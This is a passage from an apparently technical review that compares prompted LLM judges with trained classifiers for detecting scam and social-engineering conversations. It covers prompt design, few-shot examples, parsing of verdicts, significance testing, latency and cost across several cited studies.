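In the revision, the second-pass prompt states that a detector has found a drift in the conversation, includes the dialogue as JSON and allows only two answers, fraudulent or genuine. The detector makes mistakes, but the model can't answer that there was no drift or that the case is unclear. Şenol and colleagues suspect that this wording makes models more likely to classify legitimate requests as fraud.

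They also tried telling five LLMs where the drift was. One version of the prompt gave the location found by the detector, and a control version always gave the fourth message. Llama 4 Scout's macro-F1 rose from 0.842 to 0.870 with the detector's location and to 0.869 with the fixed one. None of the five did significantly better with the detector's location than with the control. In SEConvo the request for personal information usually comes in the second or fourth message, so the detector's location added little. The result might differ in longer conversations.

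### Adding arguments, warning signs and link ratings

Topcuoglu and colleagues compared four prompts without examples on their 2,742 real messages:

- **Plain.** Classify the message as scam, clean or uncertain, and print only the result.
- **Both sides.** Write the best argument that the message is a scam and the best argument that it is clean, then decide.
- **Warning signs.** Use a list of twelve common signs, such as unsolicited contact, urgency, unusual forms of payment and poor spelling.
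- **Link ratings.** Take into account a safety verdict on each link, based largely on scores from the website-rating service ScamAdviser.

The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human labels.

| Model | Plain | Both sides | Warning signs | Link ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.470 | 0.354 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.497 | 0.522 | 0.574 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.619 |
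| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.631 | 0.359 |
| GPT-4o | 0.616 | 0.598 | 0.608 | 0.527 |
| ChatGPT 4o1 | 0.641 | 0.623 | 0.626 | – |

Llama 3.1 8B with the plain prompt did barely better than a program that called every message a scam, which would score 0.472. It labelled about nine messages in ten as scams and recognised under 3% of the clean ones. The list of warning signs raised that to 42%, while the share of scams it caught fell only from 96% to 92%. Surprisingly, the list made the model less likely to call a message a scam, perhaps because it gave the model specific signs to look for and the model didn't find them in some clean messages.

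ChatGPT 4o1, the strongest model, scored slightly lower with either the warning signs or the two arguments than with the plain prompt. The both-sides prompt also contains contradictory instructions, first to answer with a single word and nothing else, and then to write two arguments. Clearer wording might have produced better results.

Adding link ratings to the prompt reduced detection the most. GPT-4 Turbo caught 83% of the scams with the plain prompt but only 11% with the ratings. The prompt told it to answer "scam" if a link was unsafe, but gave no rule for messages whose links were rated safe or that had no links. The model may have taken the lack of a bad rating as evidence that a message was legitimate. In the co-author offer to the soil chemist, every link before the payment page could be safe, and perhaps the payment page too. A prompt that supplies outside evidence should also tell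 the model what to conclude when that evidence shows no problem or is missing.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may respond less to such changes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models from 2025 and 2026 and found that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt, and that reducing internal reasoning changed neither accuracy nor strictness. Their task was different, so a fraud judge still needs its own test.

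### Adding examples

For few-shot prompts, Topcuoglu and colleagues randomly chose one, five or ten labelled messages and gave every model the same ones. They repeated each set-up ten times. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.610 to 0.653 with ten examples, the best result of any model with any prompt in the study. Llama 3.2 11B did best with one example, and some small models did best with five.

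Adding examples to the prompt made a larger difference on the simulated conversations in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, where average F1 rose from 0.271 to 0.517 for GPT-4o and from 0.407 to 0.679 for Llama 3. The revised SEConvo study used four training conversations in its few-shot prompt, two malicious and two benign. These examples helped some of the newer models and hurt others.

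Şenol and colleagues say examples can help because, without them, LLMs apply a broad idea of what is suspicious and flag outreach that makes proportionate requests, whereas a trained classifier learns where the labellers drew the line. If they are right, the most useful example would be a benign conversation that looks suspicious, such as one in which a conference organiser asks for a passport number to book a flight. An example of blatant fraud would probably not improve the model's judgement. Şenol and colleagues suggest adding legitimate requests to the second-pass prompt, but they have not tested this.

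The examples in the prompt can vary with the conversation. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, Chan and Chan (2026) had an LLM extract features of an incoming message, such as its urgency and the action it requests. A program then used these to search a database of confirmed scams and company policies, and added what it found to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate messages wrongly flagged, fell from 17.2% to 3.5%, although elsewhere the paper gives the lower figure as below 3%. Because the prompt received both past scams and policies, it's unclear from the result which of them helped. The method is practical because somebody can add a new type of scam to the database the day it appears, without retraining anything.

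### The four cues and the 98% result

The most striking claim for a better prompt comes from Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025), in *Domain Knowledge-Enhanced LLMs for Fraud and Concept Drift Detection*, of which a journal version appeared in *Electronics* in 2026. They told the models to look for four cues: excessive flattery or persuasion, requests for personal information, urgency about payment or access, and abrupt changes of tone or topic. On SEConvo's 360 test conversations, they report these results without and with the cues:

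| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 90% → 98% | 92% → 98% | 88% → 98% |
| DeepSeek | 75% → 76% | 80% → 73% | 67% → 88% |
| ChatGPT | 66% → 71% | 80% → 76% | 47% → 66% |
| Claude | 54% → 67% | 58% → 64% | 57% → 70% |

Recall rose for all four models, but precision fell for DeepSeek and ChatGPT. DeepSeek caught many more frauds but also raised more false alarms, which left its accuracy almost unchanged. When few conversations are fraudulent, the harm from extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit of catching more frauds.

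LLaMA improved on every measure, and its accuracy of 98% means about seven errors in 360 conversations. The size of the test set does not explain so high a figure, since allowing for sampling error alone still puts the true accuracy between roughly 96% and 99%. But SEConvo's labellers found 57 of the 400 conversations highly ambiguous. If these are spread evenly, about 51 are in the test set, and LLaMA's answers must have matched the official label on at least 44 of those. That is possible, but surprising for a model given four general hints and no examples.

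The study is hard to check. Şenol and colleagues call the models only LLaMA, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Claude, without version numbers, so nobody can repeat the test on the same ones, and they report no repeated runs. The scores without the cues match those in the May 2025 version of their other study almost exactly, which suggests that they reused the earlier results. If so, the runs with and without the cues may have taken place at different times, and part of the difference in scores could come from a change in the models or in some other part of the prompt.

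Cues taken from the test conversations would have inflated the scores. In a separate experiment on fake restaurant reviews, the authors derived their cues from labelled reviews, and they don't say whether they excluded those reviews from the test. For SEConvo, the October 2026 revision attributes the cues to the fraud-detection literature, which would rule out direct copying. The conversations could still have influenced the cues less directly, because the authors evidently knew what such conversations looked like when they wrote the prompt. The May 2025 version illustrates the method with two conversations annotated with remarks on over-complimenting, pushy requests for personal information and a drift in topic, and these remarks closely match three of the four cues.

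Later results give more reason for caution. In the revision, the two Llama 4 models score only 0.78 to 0.81 zero-shot, well below the 0.90 that the unnamed LLaMA reached without cues in 2025. The prompts and possibly the models differ, so this doesn't refute the 98%, but a developer shouldn't expect to reproduce it. The ranking of the models also changes with the dataset. On the fake reviews, LLaMA reached only 58% with cues, while Claude reached 95%. Adding four lines to a prompt costs almost nothing and is worth trying if the developer writes them before looking at the test conversations and runs the prompt with and without them on the same model in the same week.

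### Unreadable, cut-off and changing replies

A correct judgement is useless if the program can't extract it from the model's reply. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare two chatbot answers and state its verdict as A, B or tie in ordinary text. The program failed to extract a verdict from about 24% of the replies. Ayyagari then used the provider's structured-output function, which restricts the verdict field to the permitted values. Such restrictions can fail, according to *Victim as a Service*, whose system also checks every reply against the required format and queries the model again until it gets a valid one.

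If only free text is available, the program needs rules for finding the verdict. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges of whether answers are correct, tries six patterns in turn, starting with a verdict in a marked box and ending with the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. If a pattern matches more than once, the last match counts, since a model may mention one answer before giving another. Simple word searches can misread the verdict. "Incorrect" contains "correct", which the *SLMJury* parser allows for. A fraud judge might write "this is not a genuine research offer", and a program that looked only for "genuine" would record the opposite verdict.

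When no verdict can be matched in the judge's reply, the revised SEConvo study counts the conversation as benign. This rule is simple, but it makes a technical fault look like leniency. Suppose a judge would catch 90% of frauds, but 24% of its replies are unreadable, regardless of the kind of conversation. Its measured recall drops to 68%, and its false alarms drop by the same proportion. In live use, the frauds behind the unreadable replies would pass without being judged.

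It is better to keep a separate record of unreadable replies, refusals and requests blocked by a provider's content filter, and to send those conversations to another detector or a person. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses a second LLM to extract answers and instructs it to write "ABSTAIN" if the first LLM declined to answer, and to leave the confidence empty if it is missing. Filling in 0.5 instead would record a confidence that the first LLM never gave.

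Some replies are unreadable because they are cut off at a token limit. Şenol and colleagues allowed 600 tokens for Claude, Llama and Gemma, but 3,000 for GPT-6, Gemini and gpt-oss and 4,000 for DeepSeek. A label and a 40-word rationale fit easily into 600 tokens. The higher limits presumably leave room for internal reasoning, which can use up the tokens before the model writes its verdict. If a reply was cut off, the program retried once with four times the limit. Longer replies also cost more, so the limit shouldn't be higher than the model needs.

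The same request can produce different verdicts. To limit this, developers usually set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. Şenol and colleagues did so where they could, but the GPT-6 models don't accept the setting. Verdicts can vary even at zero. On one set of comparisons between chatbot answers, Ayyagari found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between identical runs at that temperature, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10%. The revised SEConvo study ran each conversation only once per model, so it can't show how often a fraud verdict would change. Small differences between two prompts in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

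Providers also change or withdraw hosted models. During Ayyagari's study, the cloud provider withdrew an older Gemini model planned for the comparison. Where the provider reports the exact model version, a developer should record it with every verdict. The developer should also set aside a few hundred labelled conversations and test the model on them again whenever the version or the prompt changes.

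## Comparing accuracy on the same conversations

In the May 2025 version of the SEConvo study, Şenol and colleagues ran their ensemble and four LLM judges on the same 360 test conversations:

| Detector (May 2025) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Ensemble | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
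| Claude | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

LLaMA beat the ensemble by eight percentage points. The other three LLMs did worse than the ensemble, and Claude scored only slightly above the 0.53 that a program would get by calling every conversation malicious. On these figures, the choice of LLM made more difference than the choice between an LLM and the ensemble. Of the conversations ChatGPT flagged, 80% were fraudulent, but it missed more than half of the frauds.

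Claude's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible for a single class. These three figures are probably averages over the two classes, whereas ChatGPT's are consistent with results for the malicious class alone, so only accuracy is safe to compare.

### Ten newer models and two larger tests

The October 2026 revision names its ten LLMs, which include Claude 5 Sonnet, two GPT-6 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open-weight models. None was trained on SEConvo's labels. Besides results on the 360 test conversations, the revision includes cross-validation on all 400 human-labelled conversations and a test of only five of the LLMs on the 1,000 extra ones. The table shows macro-F1 for the LLMs given no examples and for the trained classifiers with and without access to the unlabelled test texts.

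| Test (October 2026) | Training labels | Trained, with test texts | Trained, without test texts | Zero-shot LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 test conversations | 40 | 0.806 (ensemble) | 0.742 (Naive Bayes) | 0.747–0.828 |
| Cross-validation on 400 | 320 | 0.857 (ensemble) | 0.825 (ensemble, one run) | up to 0.820 |
| 1,000 held-out conversations | 400 | 0.888 (ensemble) | 0.820 (SVM) | 0.685–0.754 (five LLMs) |

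On the 360 conversations, none of the ten LLMs differs significantly from the ensemble. The clear lead LLaMA had in 2025 is gone, and so are the very poor scores. The ten LLMs are within about eight points of each other, whereas the four in 2025 were 36 points apart. Chance probably doesn't explain the change at the top, because a gap of eight points on 360 conversations is larger than sampling error would usually produce. Both the LLMs and the prompts differ between the versions, and the unnamed 2025 models can't be rerun to find out which mattered.

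The tie on the 360 conversations depends on the ensemble having seen the test texts. Without them, the ensemble scores 0.554, and even the best trained model, Naive Bayes, scores slightly below the weakest LLM. An LLM judge is therefore the better starting point for somebody with 40 labelled conversations and no collection of others.

Cross-validation gives the classifiers eight times as many labels but changes little for the LLMs, which need no training and judge all 400 conversations. The ensemble now leads the best LLM by 0.037 with the test texts and roughly matches it without them.

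The trained classifiers clearly beat the LLMs on the held-out set. The ensemble leads each of the five LLMs by at least 0.134 (p < 0.001 for each). The SVM that never saw the held-out texts still leads by at least 0.066, so access to those texts accounts for only part of the advantage. However, the classifiers had 400 labels and the LLMs had none. According to Şenol and colleagues, adding examples to the prompt narrows the gap.

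### Is the difference larger than chance?

When two detectors judge the same conversations, they agree on most of them, and those agreements don't show which detector is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the conversations that one detector judged correctly and the other didn't. If the detectors are equally good, either one is equally likely to be correct on each of these conversations.

The revision gives enough figures on overlapping errors to reconstruct the counts for one cross-validation run. The ensemble was right on 350 of the 400 conversations and Claude 5 Sonnet, the most accurate LLM there, on 331:

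| | Claude 5 Sonnet right | Claude 5 Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble right | 304 | 46 |
| Ensemble wrong | 27 | 23 |

They split on 73 conversations, 46 in favour of the ensemble and 27 in favour of Claude. The exact test asks how often 73 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least as unevenly:

p = 2 × [C(73, 0) + C(73, 1) + … + C(73, 27)] / 2⁷³ ≈ 0.035

Here C(73, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 73 tosses. The difference is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

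But the ensemble did better than usual in this run, with a macro-F1 of 0.874 against an average of 0.857 over five repetitions. At its average, it would have got about seven fewer conversations right, and the split would have been roughly 42 to 30. That gives a p-value of about 0.2, which is no evidence of a difference. This is consistent with the revision, which describes the ensemble as "on par" with the best LLMs on the human-labelled data.

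Making ten comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If none of the ten LLMs really differed from the ensemble, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 40%, assuming the tests were independent. The revision corrects for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 10, the next smallest by 9 and so on down to 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The smallest p-value therefore has to be below 0.005 for any difference to count as significant.

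The correction doesn't help if a developer picks the LLM with the highest test score and quotes that score as its expected accuracy. The highest of ten scores is probably due partly to luck. The developer should choose the LLM using one set of conversations and report its accuracy on another.

### Where the LLMs lose on the held-out set

The ensemble missed 18 frauds among the 1,000 held-out conversations. If we again assume that half of the conversations are malicious, its recall is 0.964, and its macro-F1 of 0.888 corresponds to about 94 false alarms among the 500 benign conversations, or a precision of about 0.84.

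False alarms account for much of the LLMs' lower scores. A judge that caught every fraud would have to flag about 230 of the 500 benign conversations to score 0.754, the best LLM result, and about 290 to score 0.685, the worst. Three of the LLM results also have noticeably lower recall (0.690, 0.742 and 0.840) than the ensemble, but the rest lose on precision.

In 2025, ChatGPT and DeepSeek did the opposite, missing many frauds and raising comparatively few false alarms. The finding that LLMs raise too many false alarms therefore applies to these models with this prompt, and may not hold for later models.

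Some of the false alarms may be due to the labels, which on the held-out set follow the simulated sender's instructions. A sender not instructed to extract anything can still ask for a birth date without a good reason, and a human labeller might have called that conversation malicious, as the LLM did. The trained classifiers face the same mismatch because they learned from human labels. The SVM without access to the test texts flagged about 170 of the 500 benign conversations, which is also bad but clearly better than the 230 or more flagged by a high-recall LLM.

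### A fine-tuned BERT on a new source

Topcuoglu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about new data. They used the security company's 59,991 samples to compare the BERT model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 1,200 labelled messages with Llama 3.1 70B, given only the plain prompt.

The headline figures for BERT and the LLMs are hard to compare directly. BERT was tested on 300 messages, 100 for each label, while the LLMs were scored on all 2,742 messages, 47% of which are scams. Macro recall, the average of the recall for each of the three labels, removes most of this problem because it gives each label the same weight however common it is. On a balanced set, it equals ordinary accuracy.

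| Detector | Accuracy, original data | Macro recall, original data | Accuracy, company data | Macro recall, company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.393 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.610 | 0.535 | 0.596 | 0.527 |
| Always "scam" | 0.472 | 0.333 | 0.518 | 0.333 |

*The original data are the balanced 300 messages for BERT and all 2,742 for the other two rows.*

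BERT does better on the kind of data it was trained on than the paper suggests. Topcuoglu and colleagues describe it as slightly behind the larger LLMs, but its macro recall was 0.590, while the best of the nine LLMs reached 0.579 with the plain prompt. I would still call this a draw, because with only 300 test messages BERT's true figure could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.65, and 0.590 was the best result from eight training configurations.

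On the company's data, BERT loses about two thirds of its margin over guessing, while Llama loses almost none. With almost 60,000 samples, chance can't explain the difference between the two models. BERT is less accurate there than a program that always answers "scam", and Llama beats that program by only eight percentage points.

Topcuoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller LLMs on the same 1,200 examples, and these scored slightly below BERT on the balanced test, at 0.543 (Mistral 7B) and 0.553 (Llama 3.1 8B). But they tested only BERT and the prompted Llama 3.1 70B on the company's data, so it is unclear whether BERT did badly there because it is a small encoder or because it had learned from 1,200 messages from other sources, in which case a fine-tuned LLM might have dropped just as far.

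### Can the source explain the disagreement?

The term "unseen data" has different meanings in the two studies. SEConvo's 1,000 extra conversations come from the same generator as the 400 used for training, whereas the company's samples come from a different collection. The results may differ because a trained classifier is more accurate than a general-purpose model when new conversations resemble its training data, but less accurate when the source changes.

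Several results fit this explanation. BERT matched the best LLMs on messages from its training sources and fell behind only on the company's messages. Eder's word-based classifier caught far fewer frauds in a corpus it had not been trained on, although that experiment had no LLM judge. The explanation is also plausible because a prompted LLM has had no chance to learn the phrases of one generator or the habits of one group of labellers.

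A prompted LLM's accuracy can fall even when the source of the conversations stays the same, although the reconciliation would also suggest that such models score about the same everywhere. Llama 3.1 70B did score about the same everywhere in Topcuoglu and colleagues' experiment. In the SEConvo revision, however, all ten LLMs scored between 0.747 and 0.828 on the 360 test conversations, but the five that also judged the held-out conversations scored only 0.685 to 0.754 on those, even though the same generator wrote both sets. The different labelling rule may explain the drop.

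The studies also differ in too many other ways for a reliable test. One used whole conversations, two labels, LLMs from 2026 and classifiers that count words. The other used mostly posts and screenshots of one or two messages, three labels, LLMs from 2023 and 2024, and BERT. The company's labellers may also have applied the "uncertain" label differently from those who labelled BERT's training data, which would lower BERT's accuracy more than that of an LLM that never learned from those labels.

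I think the change of source is the most likely main cause, at perhaps 70%, because Eder's results show the same kind of drop with a different type of classifier. An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this question. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* provides 1,350 simulated conversations in which the sender poses as a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist. These roles closely match three of SEConvo's four, but the text was written by open-weight LLMs rather than GPT-4-Turbo. Testing the ten LLMs and the SEConvo-trained SVM on these conversations would change the generator while keeping the type of fraud nearly the same.

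### Fine-tuned LLMs against prompted LLMs

Some studies compare LLMs with each other and report that the smaller ones are more accurate, but these have usually been fine-tuned on the task. A fine-tuned LLM has learned from labelled conversations, so its results belong with those of specialised classifiers, even if it is about a hundred times the size of BERT.

Two studies of Korean phone scams make this comparison, and the same police researcher is first author of both. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* uses voice-phishing calls obtained from the police and benign calls from several other sources. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use 571 calls in which the scammer poses as a prosecutor. They cut these into 11,356 partial conversations and add an equal number of benign ones, in which a genuine police officer summons someone to the station.

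| Model | Use | Counter-Scam: accuracy | Counter-Scam: benign flagged | SCRIPTMIND: accuracy | SCRIPTMIND: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | prompted | 0.97 | 2.7% | 0.90 | about 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | prompted | 0.87 | 24.6% | 0.70 | about 58% |
| EEVE 10.8B | fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.98 | about 2% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.85 | about 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuned | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | about 2% |
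| Llama 3.2 1B | fine-tuned | 0.63 | – | 0.91 | about 12% |

EEVE, a model adapted to Korean, comes first or joint first in both studies. In SCRIPTMIND, it beats GPT-4o at detection by eight points. The 13% advantage in that paper's abstract also covers predicting the scammer's next sentence and explaining the scammer's intent.

The clearest evidence that training helps is EEVE's performance without it. With ordinary prompting, it had an accuracy of 0.71 and flagged about 42% of the benign conversations. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B labelled almost every conversation a scam, which gave it an accuracy of exactly 0.50.

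Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a better detector than a good prompted LLM. Only three of the seven fine-tuned models in SCRIPTMIND beat GPT-4o. Model size is a poor guide to which fine-tuned models do well, since the 1B Llama beats the 8B Llama in SCRIPTMIND but is far behind it in Counter-Scam. Unlike GPT-4o, the weaker fine-tuned models also tend to err by missing scams. In SCRIPTMIND, SOLAR missed about 30% of the scam segments and Llama 3.1 8B about 38%, while GPT-4o missed almost none. For a warning service, missed scams could be a more serious fault than false alarms.

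The choice of benign conversations matters about as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o flagged 2.7% of benign calls in Counter-Scam, where many were financial consultations or everyday talk, and about 20% in SCRIPTMIND, where all were police summonses. Both papers list the model as "chatgpt-4o-latest", and OpenAI may have served different versions under that name, but a version change is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

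Both designs favour the trained models. In Counter-Scam, the fraudulent and benign calls come from different sources, and a fine-tuned model can learn to tell the sources apart, which a prompted LLM can't do because it isn't trained on the data. In SCRIPTMIND, each call yields about 20 overlapping segments, so a fair test has to keep all segments of a call in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model is tested on calls that were partly in its training data. Neither study tests the detectors on a new source, so neither contradicts Topcuoglu and colleagues.

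Counter-Scam also tests models on sorting scam text messages into seven types, and the prompted LLMs do badly at this. GPT-4o misclassified 327 of 501 messages about overseas payment fraud and Gemini misclassified 162, while the fine-tuned EEVE and SOLAR misclassified 5 and 10. Both commercial models got all 50 cases of "voice spam" wrong. Errors this consistent suggest that the models didn't know what the police analysts meant by the categories. Defining the categories in the prompt might fix much of this without labelled examples. A similar misunderstanding is less likely to explain the results on plain scam detection, since most people roughly agree on what a scam call is.

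### Pipelines built from prompted LLMs

ConvoSentinel, an LLM pipeline, has a published macro-F1 of 0.80 on SEConvo's official test split. That is about the same as the revised ensemble (0.806) and within the range that the ten newer LLMs reached with a single prompt. The pipeline originally ran on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both from 2023, so its extra steps may have helped more then than they would now.

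On the corpus from *Personalized Attacks*, where ConvoSentinel did worse, its creators' colleagues compared it with plain prompting and with their own system, SE-OmniGuard:

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 0.520 | 0.407 |
| Llama 3 8B, few-shot | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| ConvoSentinel on Llama 3 | 0.530 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.578 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.668 | 0.517 |
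| ConvoSentinel on GPT-4o | 0.680 | 0.640 |
| SE-OmniGuard | 0.813 | 0.815 |

The table lists GPT-4o, but the paper's description of the experiment names GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. The low scores would be less surprising if they came from the smaller model.

Zero-shot GPT-4o made the opposite error to the newer LLMs on SEConvo, missing most attacks. Its scores are consistent with a test in which it caught 47 of 300 malicious conversations and flagged none of 300 benign ones. It caught four of 100 attacks by people posing as journalists. SE-OmniGuard uses three small LLMs to check separately for exploitation of the victim's personality, known manipulation tactics and requests for sensitive information, then a larger LLM to evaluate their reports. Its scores correspond to catching about four in five attacks and wrongly flagging about one in five benign conversations.

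Part of SE-OmniGuard's advantage comes from the researchers telling it the victim's personality traits, which a real detector rarely knows. The experiment can show whether one arrangement of LLMs beats another, but it included no small trained classifier to compare them with. A useful addition would have been a logistic regression, which the researchers could have trained in an afternoon on the 450 conversations set aside for training.

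Accuracy in that study also depended on the attack's outcome. Failed attacks were easier to detect because the sender kept asking openly for information. Partly successful attacks were harder to detect because the sender built trust without yet obtaining anything. Two corpora with the same types of fraud can therefore differ in difficulty because the simulated victims in one are more trusting.

LLMs tuned for content moderation are trained to recognise harmful content, but not necessarily fraud. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Preserving Real-Time Scam Detection and Conversational Scambaiting*, tried several of them, including LlamaGuard and MD-Judge, in a system that detects a scammer and then replies in the victim's place. Strict moderation lowered the risk of revealing personal information, while looser moderation allowed longer exchanges and so improved detection.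 Because the system influences the conversation it has to classify, the accuracy of a model used this way isn't comparable with that of a detector reading a finished transcript.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both detectors should judge the same conversations, with the same labels and the same amount of text. Topcuoglu and colleagues' first comparison of BERT with the LLMs used test sets with different mixtures of labels, which reversed the ranking of BERT and Llama 3.1 70B. The benign conversations should include some with real recruiters, conference organisers and police officers who ask for personal details, because a set made up only of small talk would have made GPT-4o look almost faultless on Korean calls.

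The classifier needs a realistic number of labels. With 40, the result on SEConvo mostly shows that 40 is too few. Comparing several sizes, say 40, 160 and 400, is more useful because a developer can see how many labels it takes to make the labelling worthwhile. The LLM should have a comparable chance to learn the labellers' rules, through a written definition or a few examples. Researchers should also report whether the LLM had any training on the task, since a score of 0.98 means something very different for EEVE than for GPT-4o.

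At least one test set should come from a source not used in training, such as another platform, another generator or a later year. For an LLM judge, this means the conversations must not appear in the LLM's own training text. SEConvo has been public since 2024, so the training text of recent models may include parts of it. Any overlap would normally have raised their scores, which would strengthen the finding that they did worse than the specialised classifiers on the held-out set and weaken the finding that they did equally well on the 360 conversations.

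Finally, the test set has to be large enough to detect the difference in question. In the revision, scores of about 0.82 on the 360 test conversations have 95% confidence intervals from roughly 0.77 to 0.86, a range that includes most of the ten LLMs' scores. Paired testing helps only moderately. If two detectors disagree on 18% of conversations, as the ensemble and Claude 5 Sonnet did, measuring the difference in accuracy to within three percentage points takes about 800 conversations, and an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference takes about 1,600. Few of the test sets for whole conversations are that large. A developer who can label only 300 should treat any gap below about five points as a tie and choose on speed and price.

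## Measuring response time and cost

On SEConvo's official test split, the ensemble and the ten newer LLMs were too close in accuracy to rank, so a developer could reasonably choose between them on speed and price. Speed and price depend on more than the model. The same LLM can take half a second or three seconds to judge a conversation, depending on the length of its reply and how busy the provider is.

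### Where the waiting time comes from

A request to a hosted LLM first travels over the network and waits in a queue until the provider has a machine free. Reading the input and writing the reply take up the rest, so roughly:

latency = network and queue + reading + (output tokens × time per token)

Time to first token is the wait until the first piece of the reply arrives. It matters a great deal in a chat, because the user can start reading then, but a fraud warning cannot appear until the label arrives. If the label comes first and the provider streams the reply, the program can show the warning while the model is still writing its explanation. If the prompt asks for the explanation first, so that it can inform the label, the warning has to wait until the explanation is finished. A model that reasons internally before replying delays the label in either case.

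Valdes Gonzalez (2026) measured time to first token and total time in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with five tokens. In four classification tasks where it was given no examples, its median time to first token was 1.06 to 1.36 seconds, and its median total time was 52 to 71 milliseconds (ms) longer, so the remaining four tokens took about 13 to 18 ms each. At that speed, a 90-token reply with a label and a short rationale would take two to three seconds in total. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one median from another and assumes a constant generation speed.

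Input length made almost no difference to response time. Claude's median total time was 1,394 ms for inputs averaging 84 tokens and 1,313 ms for inputs averaging 367. GPT-4o was slightly faster on one task when the prompt included examples, although the examples doubled the prompt's length. More text can't have sped it up, so the difference probably came from the network or the load on the provider.

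### Why the slowest requests matter

The median latency, or p50, is the time within which half of all requests finish. The 95th and 99th percentiles (p95 and p99) are the times within which 95% and 99% finish. On a site that sends 10,000 requests a day, 500 take longer than the p95 and 100 longer than the p99.

Suppose the soil chemist is about to type in his card number, and a warning has to appear within two seconds. Claude's median response time on short sentences was 1.4 seconds, but its 95th percentile (p95) was 2.05 seconds, so slightly more than one warning in twenty would arrive too late. A late warning helps the chemist no more than no warning at all. If a judge recognises 90% of frauds but 5% of those warnings arrive late, its effective recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%.

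The slowest requests can take much longer than the median. On news articles, with examples in the prompt, Claude's median response time was 1.0 second, but its p99 was 5.8 seconds.

Systems that make several LLM calls per verdict are more likely to be delayed by a slow request. One of the judges that Nasrabadi compared with JurEE sent GPT-3.5 six separate requests for each message, one per class, and waited for each reply before sending the next. Sending all six at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. The system would still have to wait for the slowest reply, and if the delays were independent, the chance that at least one of the six exceeded the p95 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A live system therefore needs a time limit and a fallback for when it expires, such as a small classifier's score.

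Dividing the total time for a test set by the number of texts measures throughput, which can be very different from latency. Nasrabadi's base-size encoder classified 2,175 messages in 6.39 seconds on two graphics processors (GPUs), or 2.9 ms per message. But the program handled 128 messages at a time, so each batch took about 0.38 seconds, and every message in it waited at least that long for a result. On a live site, the first message would also have to wait for the batch to fill. Throughput is useful for estimating how many machines an overnight review needs, but not how long the chemist would wait.

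### The SEConvo timings from 2025

The only timings Şenol and colleagues report in the May 2025 version of the SEConvo study are the total times each system took to process the test set. The last column divides each total by the 360 conversations in the set to give an average time per conversation.

| System (May 2025) | Total, seconds | Seconds per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble system | 77 | 0.21 |
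| LLaMA | 172 | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT | 190 | 0.53 |
| Claude | 243 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek | 365 | 1.01 |

The ensemble system was between 2.2 and 4.7 times as fast as the LLMs, but the study doesn't report the hardware or the number of requests running at once. An average LLaMA verdict took about half a second if the program sent one conversation at a time, but nearer five seconds if it sent ten at a time. The totals also don't show how long the slowest requests took.

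It is also unclear whether the 77 seconds are for the ensemble alone or for the whole system, including the LLM that judges the flagged conversations, because the text, a figure and a table in that version are inconsistent. For the ensemble alone, 0.21 seconds per conversation would be surprisingly slow. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, found that a logistic regression with TF-IDF took about a hundredth of a second for 189 texts. However, ImpKmeans, a member of the 2025 ensemble, may be slower than logistic regression, and the 77 seconds could include training.

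The 77 seconds is more consistent with the whole system than with the ensemble classifier alone. At its reported precision and recall, the classifier would have flagged about half of the conversations. If nearly all of the 77 seconds went on LLM calls for those conversations, each call took about 0.4 seconds, close to LLaMA's 0.48. In that case, the classifier itself is much faster than it appears in the table.

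The October 2026 revision reports costs in dollars but gives no run times in its main text or appendix. Şenol and colleagues have published their code and prompts, so a developer can time the same requests on the intended hardware.

### Encoders against LLM services

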